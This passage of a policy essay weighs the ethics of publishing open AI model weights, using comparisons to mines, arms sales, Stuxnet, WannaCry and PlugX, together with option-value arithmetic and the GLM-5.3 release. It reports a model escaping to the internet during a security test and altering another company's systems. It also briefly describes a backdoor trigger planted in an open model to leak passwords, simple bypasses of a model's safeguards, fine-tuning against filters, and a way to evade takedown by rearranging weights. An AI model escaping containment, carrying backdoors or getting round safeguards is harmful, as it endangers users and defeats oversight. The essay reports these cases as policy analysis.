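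Consent is a problem even in wartime. The Cyber Law Toolkit describes a hypothetical state that builds a worm to destroy an enemy's command system. The worm is designed to stay inactive elsewhere, but its makers see a moderate chance that it will escape and ruin many civilian consoles in a neutral country. On one view, the proportionality calculation covers only harm in the enemy state, partly because lawyers do not want to extend to neutral countries a rule that tolerates some civilian harm. On the more widely supported view, it includes foreseeable harm everywhere. Even then, the attack might be lawful if the command system was important enough, although some of the damage would fall on people whose country had stayed out of the war.

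Future people are in a weaker position still, because they cannot object, move away or vote. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. He argued that it makes no moral difference that the child did not exist when the person left the glass. If he was right, an assessor should not give an injury less weight just because the victim is not yet born, but may do so if the injury is less likely to happen.

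But lack of consent alone cannot make a release wrong, because that rule would also forbid dams and everything else that lasts, which all put risks on people who had no say. Developers owe the people they put at risk a reason those people could reasonably accept, such as a shared benefit or a risk that is small compared with the ones they already face. Such a reason is easier to give for a model that helps their doctors than for one whose main advantage over existing models is finding ways to break into computers.

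### How far the next person's choice excuses the supplier

A mine can do harm without anyone making a further decision, whereas somebody has to decide to misuse a model. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when a second person freely and deliberately exploits a situation to do harm, with full knowledge, we normally treat that person, rather than whoever created the situation, as the cause of the harm. If a man buys a kitchen knife and stabs someone with it, we blame him, not the shopkeeper.

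This is the best defence the developer of an open model has, but the Exchange hack shows its limits. Any criminal who used the entrances acted freely, yet Adams and colleagues hold the original hackers responsible for leaving them open. The hackers could easily have foreseen the abuse and could have prevented it with a better password. They also had no right to be in the servers, an important difference from a company that lawfully publishes its own product. A supplier's responsibility therefore seems to rise with how predictable the misuse was and how easily the supplier could have hindered it. It falls if the wrongdoer could have got the same help elsewhere.

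The argument from free choice is also weaker when a supplier deals with millions of people. Suppose that three million people download a model and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it for serious harm. The expected number who do so is three, and the chance of at least one is about 95%, even though nobody can say who it will be and each person is free not to. A developer who knows this cannot call the harm unforeseeable, although each wrongdoer is still fully to blame for the harm they cause.

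People have a duty to clean up what they released only if they still can. Stuxnet's makers probably could have removed their stray copies, so they had little excuse for leaving them. A developer cannot remove published model weights, so it has no duty to do so. But it knowingly made removal impossible by publishing them, so it still bears some responsibility for what follows. Because it won't be able to clean up afterward, it has more reason to prepare before release.

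### Mine, arms sale or published discovery?

Critics of open weights could compare them to land mines. Both last, neither can be recalled by whoever released them, and both can harm people nobody chose to target. The best reply is that a mine has one function and needs no further human decision to do harm, while most people who run a model never harm anyone. The comparison fits worms much better, though it understates their danger because mines do not multiply.

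Unlike a mine, arms that are sold cause harm only if someone later chooses to use them. The seller knows that a bad customer may misuse them and has a duty to be careful about who gets them. Defenders of open models can answer that arms are made for violence and models mostly are not. The comparison is also weak in a way that counts against the developer. An arms dealer can refuse a customer, or stop supplying ammunition and spare parts to one who misuses the arms, but a developer who publishes weights can do neither once they are out. Arms sales are therefore more like restricted access, where a developer picks the recipients, or the sale of a model adapted for attacks, than like publishing weights.

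Knowledge from a published discovery, such as a mathematical method or a description of a software flaw, spreads permanently. Anyone can use it, the benefits may be large, and harm depends on what readers do. People who favour openness can add that others would probably have made the same discovery soon anyway. The strongest reply is that readers of a paper still need the skill to do the work themselves, whereas a model does part of it for them. An equivalent of a leading model also appears only if another organisation pays to develop one, though several have been doing so within months.

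The closest comparison to open weights is a discovery published as a working tool, such as the password-stealing program Mimikatz. Its code was free to anyone. Security staff use it to test their own networks, and NotPetya's makers built a modified version into their worm. Most people would hold them responsible for the damage at Maersk, and few would call the publication of Mimikatz an attack. It is still fair to ask whether publishing it made the attack easier, and whether the benefit to defenders outweighed the harm. The same questions apply to open weights. The answers may be less reassuring for a general-purpose model, which can help with many more kinds of harm than stealing passwords, and also with far more kinds of good.

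### Which duties carry over

| Duty | For malware that spreads | For general-purpose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Yes | Yes, by testing what a hostile holder could do |
| Restrict the targets | Yes | Not for the weights as a whole |
| Build in an end | Yes, with a back-up | No, because it would end the benefits too |
| Keep a record and share it | Yes | In part: what was released and its known hazards, not who holds it |
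| Clear what remains | Yes, where the makers still can | No, but the developer should help those at risk |

The Article 36 duty to review needs some adjustment for models. Reviewers look for illegal use in "some or all circumstances", but almost any general-purpose tool is illegal to use in some circumstances. Reviewers of a model would do better to ask how much marginal risk it adds. The moral reason to ask this is stronger for weights than for most weapons, because a state can stop firing a missile it finds faulty but can't recall weights after their release.

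A record of a model's hazards, like a minefield map, is useful only if it reaches people in time. If a developer finds before release that a model is good at exploiting a certain kind of hospital equipment, the developer can tell the manufacturer and wait for a fix. If the developer publishes the warning with the weights, attackers and hospitals will learn of the weakness on the same day.

The least certain question is how much a developer owes to people whom others later harm with its model. If the developer knew of a specific danger and released the model anyway, the mine rules suggest that it should at least contribute technical help or money, just as the side that laid the mines must help the side that clears them. None of the comparisons supports making the developer pay for every crime committed with the model. A rule that strict would also apply to the developers of Mimikatz and to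 anyone else who publishes a tool useful to both security staff and criminals.

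## Choosing between release, delay and partial access

Even after a developer has tested a model and estimated how long it would add to risk, comparing only the expected benefits and harms of publishing it can lead to the wrong decision. That comparison leaves out the option of waiting and deciding later, which the developer permanently loses by publishing.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land. They showed that planners who expect to learn more should count the loss of future options against any irreversible choice, even if they don't mind risk itself. They used the term quasi-option value for the value of keeping a choice open while the planner learns more. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices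 too readily.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it in either period causes a harm of 150. One period of testing would show for certain whether it is dangerous.

| Choice | Value if safe (90%) | Value if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −130 | 5 |
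| Wait one period, learn, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Offer monitored hosted access worth 4 while learning, then decide | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| Wait without learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the developer never publishes, because a release in the second period would bring a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 15. The quasi-option value is 9, the difference between the value of waiting with and without the prospect of learning. Waiting to learn is worth almost twice as much as publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive expected value.

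If the harm is only 50, publishing now is worth 15, compared with 13 for waiting with hosted access and 9 for waiting without it. With these benefits and probabilities, waiting is better only if the harm exceeds 110, or 70 if the developer can offer hosted access in the meantime. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to compare the options more carefully, but immediate release is sometimes the best option.

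If the test caught only half of dangerous models, waiting would be worth 2, less than publishing now. It would have to catch more than about 71% of them to make waiting the better choice, or more than about 43% with hosted access. Evaluators often underestimate what an attacker could do with a model, so hosted access may matter more than it does in the example with a perfect test.

### When waiting loses its advantage

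Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If a model would have helped doctors diagnose patients this year, publishing it next year is too late for those who have died. The example allows for this by counting the first period's benefits as lost, but an assessor can easily overlook these losses because nobody can name the people an earlier release would have helped.

Rivals may publish an equivalent model anyway. Suppose there is an even chance that one does so immediately, whatever this developer decides. If that happens, the public gets both the benefits and the danger whether or not the developer waits. The average advantage of waiting over publishing immediately therefore falls from 4 to 2, but waiting is still better for the public. The developer may lose customers to the rival, however, so it can find waiting too expensive even when the public would gain from it.

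OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019. In August, two researchers from Brown University published a replica of the largest version, more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

Some evidence also appears only after a release. If that were the only evidence of whether a model was dangerous, the developer would learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would be worth 0 in the example. But a smaller release can often provide much of the same evidence, for instance if outside researchers receive the weights under contract. NTIA describes staged release as a way to allow time for safety research, and for risks to become apparent at one stage before the developer widens access. It cites an estimate that substantial research of this kind generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A stage that lasts a few days delays wider access only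 briefly, but may therefore produce little evidence.

### The price of a precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied option theory to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argued that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later. But he thought there should be a limit to what they pay, because almost every loss is irreversible in some sense, including the time and money spent on a precaution. Regulators therefore have to weigh what is at stake on both sides.

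Sunstein treated catastrophes separately and recommended special precautions against the worst outcomes. One of his reasons was that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm from a catastrophe. Another was that politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

Distinguishing the two principles helps when deciding whether to release a model's weights. An image generator and a model that could help someone start a pandemic are about equally hard to withdraw once their weights are published. The irreversibility principle applies to both and might justify offering either one only through hosted access for some months. The catastrophe principle applies only to the second model, and could justify keeping its weights closed even if an ordinary calculation slightly favoured release.

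### When one developer can decide for everyone

A developer's caution achieves little if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They considered a group of well-meaning people who can each take an action alone and who each estimate its value with some error. The action happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group.

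Suppose that ten developers have equally dangerous models that nobody should publish, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If ten developers each have a 10% chance of publishing by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 65%. To keep the group's chance to 10%, each developer would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time. If they all rely on the same tests, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the 65% figure is too high. If their mistakes coincided completely, the group's chance would fall to 10%, but all ten would publish whenever a mistake occurred.

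Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer somewhat to the group's judgement. If the ten developers published only when a majority voted to, the chance that six or more would wrongly vote for release would be about one in 7,000, again assuming independent mistakes. Deference can also be dangerous, because if any single member can block an action, whoever makes the most pessimistic mistake decides for the group.

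Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that leading American AI companies have asked Congress for legal protection to cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. That protection might not cover an agreement about which models to publish.

### How existing rules use irreversibility

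Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to add uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses. In deciding whether to add one, the Commission must consider, among other criteria, how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome a system produces. Outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. A hospital may be unable to undo the effects of a wrong dose, for example. The criteria do not include whether the developer could withdraw the underlying model.

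The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more relevant to releases. Developers can voluntarily follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The first appendix of the code's safety chapter lists difficulty of reversal as one of the characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, though a risk can qualify without it.

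Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code must complete a full risk assessment before they place such a model on the market. They must also have confirmed their safety framework at least two weeks earlier. They accept the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and agree to consider where adoption and research are heading. Özcan and colleagues note that because open models are hard to monitor, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

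The chapter's lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They want the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models. If it does, an open model a few months behind the leading closed models could be exempt even if it is the most capable model anyone can download.

In 2024, NTIA considered whether the United States should restrict open weights. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes NTIA's conclusion that "the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights". NTIA thought the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and proposed that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if necessary.

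This was also a decision to wait, but it did not keep every option open. The government could still pass a law later, although NTIA itself recognised that restrictions work best on models that are not yet widely released. Models published in the meantime could never be recalled. Irreversibility is therefore a problem both for a developer who publishes too soon and for a government that regulates too late. Excessive regulation is easier to reverse because it can be repealed, but the research and businesses it discouraged may not come back.

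### A framework written for open weights

The framework that the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026 comes closer to a rule for judging a particular release. Tse and colleagues set its thresholds by considering four dimensions together.

| Dimension | What the assessor considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will run the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and nobody can monitor all the copies |
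| Threat source | Who or what could set off a harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model makes possible | Skilled attackers can get more out of it than its developer released |
| Societal resilience | How much harm society can withstand and recover from | Defenders can also run and adapt the model |

A release crosses the threshold if the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Publishing the weights raises the exposure from all three, which is why Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also accept that openness may strengthen resilience if defenders adapt faster than attackers. They do not say how much lower the thresholds should be, and they combine the dimensions by overall judgement, so two careful assessors could reach different decisions about the same model.

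The result places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards or trains the model to cause harm. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release until a new evaluation.

A developer can tighten or relax access to a closed model as new evidence moves the model between zones. Once a model is open, its developer can't return it to yellow, because the measures that define that zone depend on controlling access. If new evidence then moves the model out of green, the developer can't limit most of the harm, and only others can. A developer who is unsure whether a model is green or yellow should therefore treat it as yellow, at least until further testing could no longer change the answer.

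As a co-author, Z.AI has an interest in rules that its own releases would pass. Still, the framework requires much more than most developers currently do. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards they proposed, and most met none.

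### Alternatives to publishing at once

A developer can combine several kinds of partial access, but they differ in what the developer can still take back.

| Option | Who gets access | What the developer can still take back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Users of a service the developer controls | All future use | Users must send their data to the developer and accept its restrictions |
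| Gated download | Approved recipients of the weights | Copies whose holders cooperate | One leak makes the weights public |
| Staged release | Successively wider groups | Access that later groups have not yet received | It adds little if no result could stop the next stage |
| Delay until defences are ready | Often defenders first, then everyone | The whole decision to publish | Defences may take years, or never be ready |

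The risk of a leak under gated download depends heavily on the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 recipients and more than 99% with 500. Meta shared its first LLaMA models this way, and they leaked within a week. Sharing weights with a small group of auditors may be safe enough, but sharing them with any researcher who applies probably only delays their becoming public.

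Hosted access keeps the most options open and lets the developer study misuse before deciding whether to release the weights. But it is a poor substitute for a published model when research requires the weights themselves or when a hospital cannot send patients' records to an outside company.

### GLM-5.3 as a test case

On 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Selected security firms first worked with the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through its online service before publishing the weights.

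*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models. Z.AI acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once it released the weights.

The delay does not seem to have produced lasting safeguards. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could get around the model's safeguards. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14%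 for Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted for fear of misuse.

Any benefit from the two weeks must therefore have come mainly from giving defenders a head start. Z.AI said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 that were critical or serious, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects. But fixes take time to reach users. If half of the remaining users installed a fix every ten days, about 38% would still be exposed after two weeks, and it would take about 43 days for that share to fall to 5%. It would fall much faster for software that updates automatically and much more slowly for neglected equipment.

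A developer could therefore tie the release to a condition, such as a given share of users having installed the most important fixes, instead of choosing a date. The delay would still help only with flaws that defenders found before the release. Within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, Ament and colleagues were using it to turn newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks, and a delay in August could not have fixed flaws that Mozilla had not yet discovered. If the danger had come from biology, a two-week delay would have done almost nothing to reduce it.

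A short delay may also end before independent evaluators have finished. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it 22 days later, on 8 July. If an assessment of the next version, GLM-5.3, had started when Z.AI announced the delay and had also taken 22 days, it would have finished about a week after Z.AI released the weights.

The two weeks had quasi-option value only if a bad result could have changed Z.AI's decision. Tse and colleagues write that the company published the weights once safety evaluations and preparations were complete, but neither they nor Axios mentions a finding that would have stopped the release. If Z.AI would have published regardless of the results, it gave defenders a head start but did not keep its own choice open. A developer who wants credit for a staged release should announce before each stage what result would stop the release.

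Developers may delay a release for reasons other than caution. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that developers are leaving more time between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's.

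### The case for openness

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out a leading academic case for openness in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They acknowledged that releases are irreversible, listing the inability to withdraw access among five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. They argued that openness lets more people decide how models should behave, speeds up research, makes models easier to scrutinise and reduces the largest companies' market power. They also proposed a method for assessing marginal risk, and found that existing studies of misuse had usually not done enough to establish it. Researchers have since assessed marginal risk much better for hacking than for biology.

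The argument became more urgent in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model nearly as capable as the best closed ones. @IT reports that the White House responded by accusing Chinese companies of improper distillation and hinting that it might ban American firms from using their models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then published the companies' letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI added their signatures the next day.

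In the letter (copy hosted by Microsoft, 2026), the companies argue that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem that reaches every part of the economy, rather than on one leading model. CBS News reports that they accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition as the response. They argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable capability to detect and simulate attacks.

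Hugging Face's use of an open model during the July break-in partly supports this argument. The closed models' guardrails had blocked requests for help with the investigation. A closed service with looser rules for approved defenders might have solved the same problem, but Hugging Face would have needed approval beforehand and would have had to send details of the attack to another company.

The economic case also depends on what other countries do. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules that penalise open models would give other countries the lead in them. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of companies' use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. The figure covers only one service, but it suggests that many companies could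 replace a restricted American model with a Chinese one.

### The case for restriction

In his answer to the letter, Amodei disputed one of the main claims for openness, that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Research on tampering supports him on safeguards inside the weights, since no tested method has withstood a capable attacker for long. It does not settle the letter's other claim about defence, that openness helps people find flaws in ordinary software. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the hardware that runs open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

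The letter's argument about defenders is strongest for hacking, where a defender with the same model as the attacker can find a flaw and fix it. It is much weaker for biology, where a hospital with the same model would still have no vaccine. A government could therefore accept the companies' reasoning for most models and still restrict the few that substantially help people make biological weapons.

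R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. The lag between closed and open models suggests that restriction does control the capability for a time. Restriction is much more useful when someone has a plan for that time. Anthropic's limits on Mythos gave defenders some months before open models approached it, and Mozilla used its access to fix hundreds of bugs.

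By August 2026 the American government had begun a voluntary programme to review the safety of new models, but it apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the reasons for reviewing closed models apply equally to open ones. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test because of a testing firm's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta had kept that version closed but planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which the review would apparently not cover. Considering quasi-option value, open models need review more, because a developer can still correct a closed model after a mistake.

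MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but thinks governments should ban those that fail a safety assessment. Critics reply that copies spread worldwide in minutes and that criminals would ignore the ban. He answers that most people would still need a hosting platform or a cloud company to get or run the model, and that the law can reach both. Past leaks and takedowns weaken his argument for bans imposed after publication, because determined users have repeatedly found other sources. His argument is much stronger when a model fails the assessment before publication, since the developer then holds the only copies. A developer outside the country's jurisdiction could still publish, so he wants the United States and China to cooperate.

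### Proposals between the two sides

Some proposals would make open models safer without stopping their release. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority, because most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. A safer American model would reduce accidental harm by ordinary users but do little to stop an attacker, who could still choose a more dangerous model or remove the safer one's safeguards.

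The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want if they publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would help businesses plan, but a fixed timetable is hard to reconcile with the value of waiting. Requiring models to pass first preserves that value only if evaluators can fail a model even when customers are expecting its release and a Chinese competitor has just published something similar.

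China may itself be turning away from open release. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, describes a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls. CNAS, introducing its paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, described them as a sign of a possible shift in policy.

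Such controls would reduce the pressure from rivals who might publish first, and so make waiting more attractive. But quasi-option value depends on a developer who waits being able to publish later, which the controls might prevent. In the original example, if a law passed before the second period might forbid all releases, even of safe models, then waiting without hosted access would be worth less than publishing now if the chance of such a law exceeded about 44%. With hosted access worth 4, the chance would have to exceed about 89%. A developer who fears a ban may therefore rush to publish, so a government considering one should make clear early on that developers will still be allowed to release models with good evidence of safety.

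## Containing harm after a release or an outbreak

A developer may publish a model's weights and learn a month later that the model gives real help to people who want to build a weapon. Nobody can collect the copies, but platforms, cloud companies and governments can still make the model harder to get, run and use for harm. Containing a worm that is already spreading requires other tools.

### Making published weights harder to use

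No single measure stops everyone who might misuse a published model.

| Measure | Whom it stops | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by hosting platforms | People who browse for a model, and software that downloads it automatically | Anyone with a saved copy or a file-sharing link |
| Refusal by companies that run models for others | People without suitable hardware | Customers of a less careful company |
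| Identity checks on rented processors | People who need large machines and fear being traced | Users of stolen accounts, front companies or their own machines |
| Export controls on chips | Foreign states and firms that need many processors | Anyone who already has enough hardware, or needs only a small model |
| Faster patching | Attackers who rely on known flaws | Attackers who look for machines that nobody updates |
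| Screening of DNA orders | People who must buy DNA from a company that screens | Laboratories that can make their own |

A hosting platform can usually act fastest, since its own terms let it remove a model without a court order. Takedowns have so far missed many altered copies, but a platform could look for them by comparing the weights in each new upload with those of the withdrawn model. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so this comparison could reveal a copy even where the hashes differ. An uploader who knew about the check could evade it by rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, though many people who repost a model wouldn't go to that trouble.

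Companies that run open models for others can refuse to offer a dangerous one, or add the kind of filters used on closed models. In a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and Nvidia recommend controls that a company can update quickly, such as filters on questions and answers and limits on each customer's use, because retraining and redistributing the weights may be too slow to keep up with new threats. They also warn that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. If one company runs the model without filters, users can go there to avoid the other companies' restrictions. At least one company was already selling access to altered models in September 2026.

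Someone who has the weights but no suitable machine can also rent processors to run the model. The cloud company usually can't tell which model a customer is running without inspecting the customer's data, so it has to check the customer instead. It can ask for identification, keep records for the police and close accounts. It is much less likely to notice someone retraining a model, because the job can be very small. The fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models was small enough that it could have passed for a student's project.

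Suppose that 1,000 casual users and 10 determined ones want to misuse a model, and that removal, refusal and identity checks each stop 60% of the casual users who reach them but only 5% of the determined ones. About 64 casual users and eight or nine determined ones remain. This 93% drop in the total would be a large success against fake nudes but nearly a failure against a pathogen, because most of the determined users remain.

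Copies of a published model that strangers have tampered with can also harm people who use them in good faith. Help Net Security describes how the firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models. When the trigger appeared in its input, the altered model disclosed a project's passwords. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file is the one its developer published, before testing how the model behaves. This check protects companies that use it from altered copies, but it doesn't stop people from using altered copies deliberately.

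### What export controls can still reach

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could withdraw a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The requirement included foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July with more safeguards, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

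A letter like that would achieve little against a model people have already downloaded. American export rules generally don't apply to technology and software that someone has lawfully published, and a foreign holder of the file doesn't need to ask for a licence. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced processors are the most obvious one, because a state that wants to run thousands of copies of a large model, or adapt it further, still needs the hardware. Such controls slow large users down but don't affect a criminal with one graphics card and a small model.

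Controls on people reach a little further. Under its deemed export rule, the United States can require a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national on American soil. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former official Chris McGuire says the Biden administration mostly exempted emerging technologies from this rule because of concerns about the effect on business. A government could use similar rules against a consultant who adapts a published model for a foreign weapons programme, but it would first have to find out about the work.

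An order to take published weights offline might also conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Controls on physical chips avoid most of this free-speech problem.

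Chinese export controls would face the same limit. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads Beijing's draft controls as a signal that it could stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. Such controls could keep the next model in China, but copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 already saved abroad would still work.

### Stopping the harm instead of the model

Someone with a dangerous model still has to break into a computer or obtain a pathogen before anyone gets hurt. Defences at that step work against every attacker, including one who uses a stolen model or no AI at all. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* considers the extreme case, in which defenders could stop even a superintelligent system when it tried to do harm. Openly available AI would then no longer threaten human survival, but such defences are still a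 long way off, as the title suggests.

For software, containing harm mostly means patching faster. Guan and colleagues recommend that owners automate the testing of patches and forecast how long each will take to install. Testing causes much of the delay, but it is needed because a faulty update can stop a hospital's machines, just as an attack can. An owner who knows that a patch will take two months can disconnect the affected machine in the meantime.

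In biology, defenders can update the screening of DNA orders almost as easily. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After the software's makers updated it, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Someone who can place many orders could still exploit the remaining 3%, and screening doesn't stop a laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser.

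Some researchers think defences of this kind should be the main response to dangerous models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restrictions on the spread of capabilities are hard to enforce and leave society fragile, because the protection ends once a single capable model gets out. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. In a related argument, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) says resilience and risk management should be core parts of national AI strategy. Resilience doesn't require knowing who holds a model's weights, and it leaves researchers and hospitals free to use them. Better disease surveillance would also be worth having even if no terrorist ever used AI.

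The weakness of resilience is that defences take time to build. Suppose a published capability creates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe until defences are ready. The total chance is about 2% if that takes two years and about 7.7% if it takes eight. Software makers can often finish within two years, while building a vaccine factory or replacing old hospital equipment may take eight. The people who must pay for these defences are rarely those who published the model. Resilience therefore makes sense as the main response where defenders can catch up within months. Where they can't, it is still the best option left after a release, but a government that relied on it from the start would be accepting several years of risk.

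### Turning malware against itself

Defenders have stopped malware by using features that its makers built in. The WannaCry worm had one that worked as a kill switch. Each new copy first tried to reach a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered, and shut itself down if it got an answer. On 12 May 2017, the day the outbreak began, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it for about $11. He didn't know this would stop the worm. He needed no legal authority, since anyone may register an unused address.

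By then WannaCry was locking files on machines around the world. Guan and colleagues estimate that it encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The switch did not unlock any of them, and it did not protect machines that couldn't reach the address, such as some behind company firewalls. Other people soon released versions without the check. In December 2018 Kryptos Logic, the security firm that ran the address, counted connections from more than 600,000 internet addresses in one week. Many of the connecting machines still carried the worm, which stayed harmless only as long as someone kept the address online.

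The Emotet malware spread mainly through email attachments, and its operators sold access to infected machines to other criminals. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took over its servers. American authorities counted more than 1.6 million infected computers over the previous nine and a half months. Emotet regularly fetched updates from its servers, so German federal police replaced the update with their own file. The file cut each machine's link to the criminals and then removed Emotet on 25 April.

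The police waited three months before removing Emotet so that investigators could collect evidence and owners could look for other infections. Their file removed only Emotet and left any ransomware or password stealers that Emotet had already installed. German police treated the removal as a step in a criminal investigation, a less obvious basis for changing files on computers in other countries. Some of the people behind Emotet also remained free, and in November 2021 criminals began rebuilding it using machines infected by another program, TrickBot.

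### PlugX, the worm that anyone could have bought

The makers of the PlugX worm had apparently lost interest in it by the time anyone removed it. PlugX is a spying tool that hackers have used since at least 2008. The US Justice Department says that China's government paid a group known as Mustang Panda to develop one version of it. That version copies itself to USB drives, so it can reach computers with no internet connection (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*).

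All known samples of one variant of the PlugX malware connected to a single internet address. The French security firm Sekoia acquired that address for $7 in September 2023, according to Vumetric's *Researchers sinkhole PlugX malware server with 2.5 million unique IPs* (2024). The firm had expected a few thousand victims, The Record reports. Over six months, it saw about 2.5 million different internet addresses from 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 connecting each day. The daily figure is a better guide to the number of infected machines, since one machine may use many addresses over six months.

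Aimé and Meslay point out that although the botnet looked dead, whoever owned the address could send the infected machines any command. For $7, a criminal could have taken control of tens of thousands of computers. An abandoned worm therefore remains a risk even if it never infects another machine.

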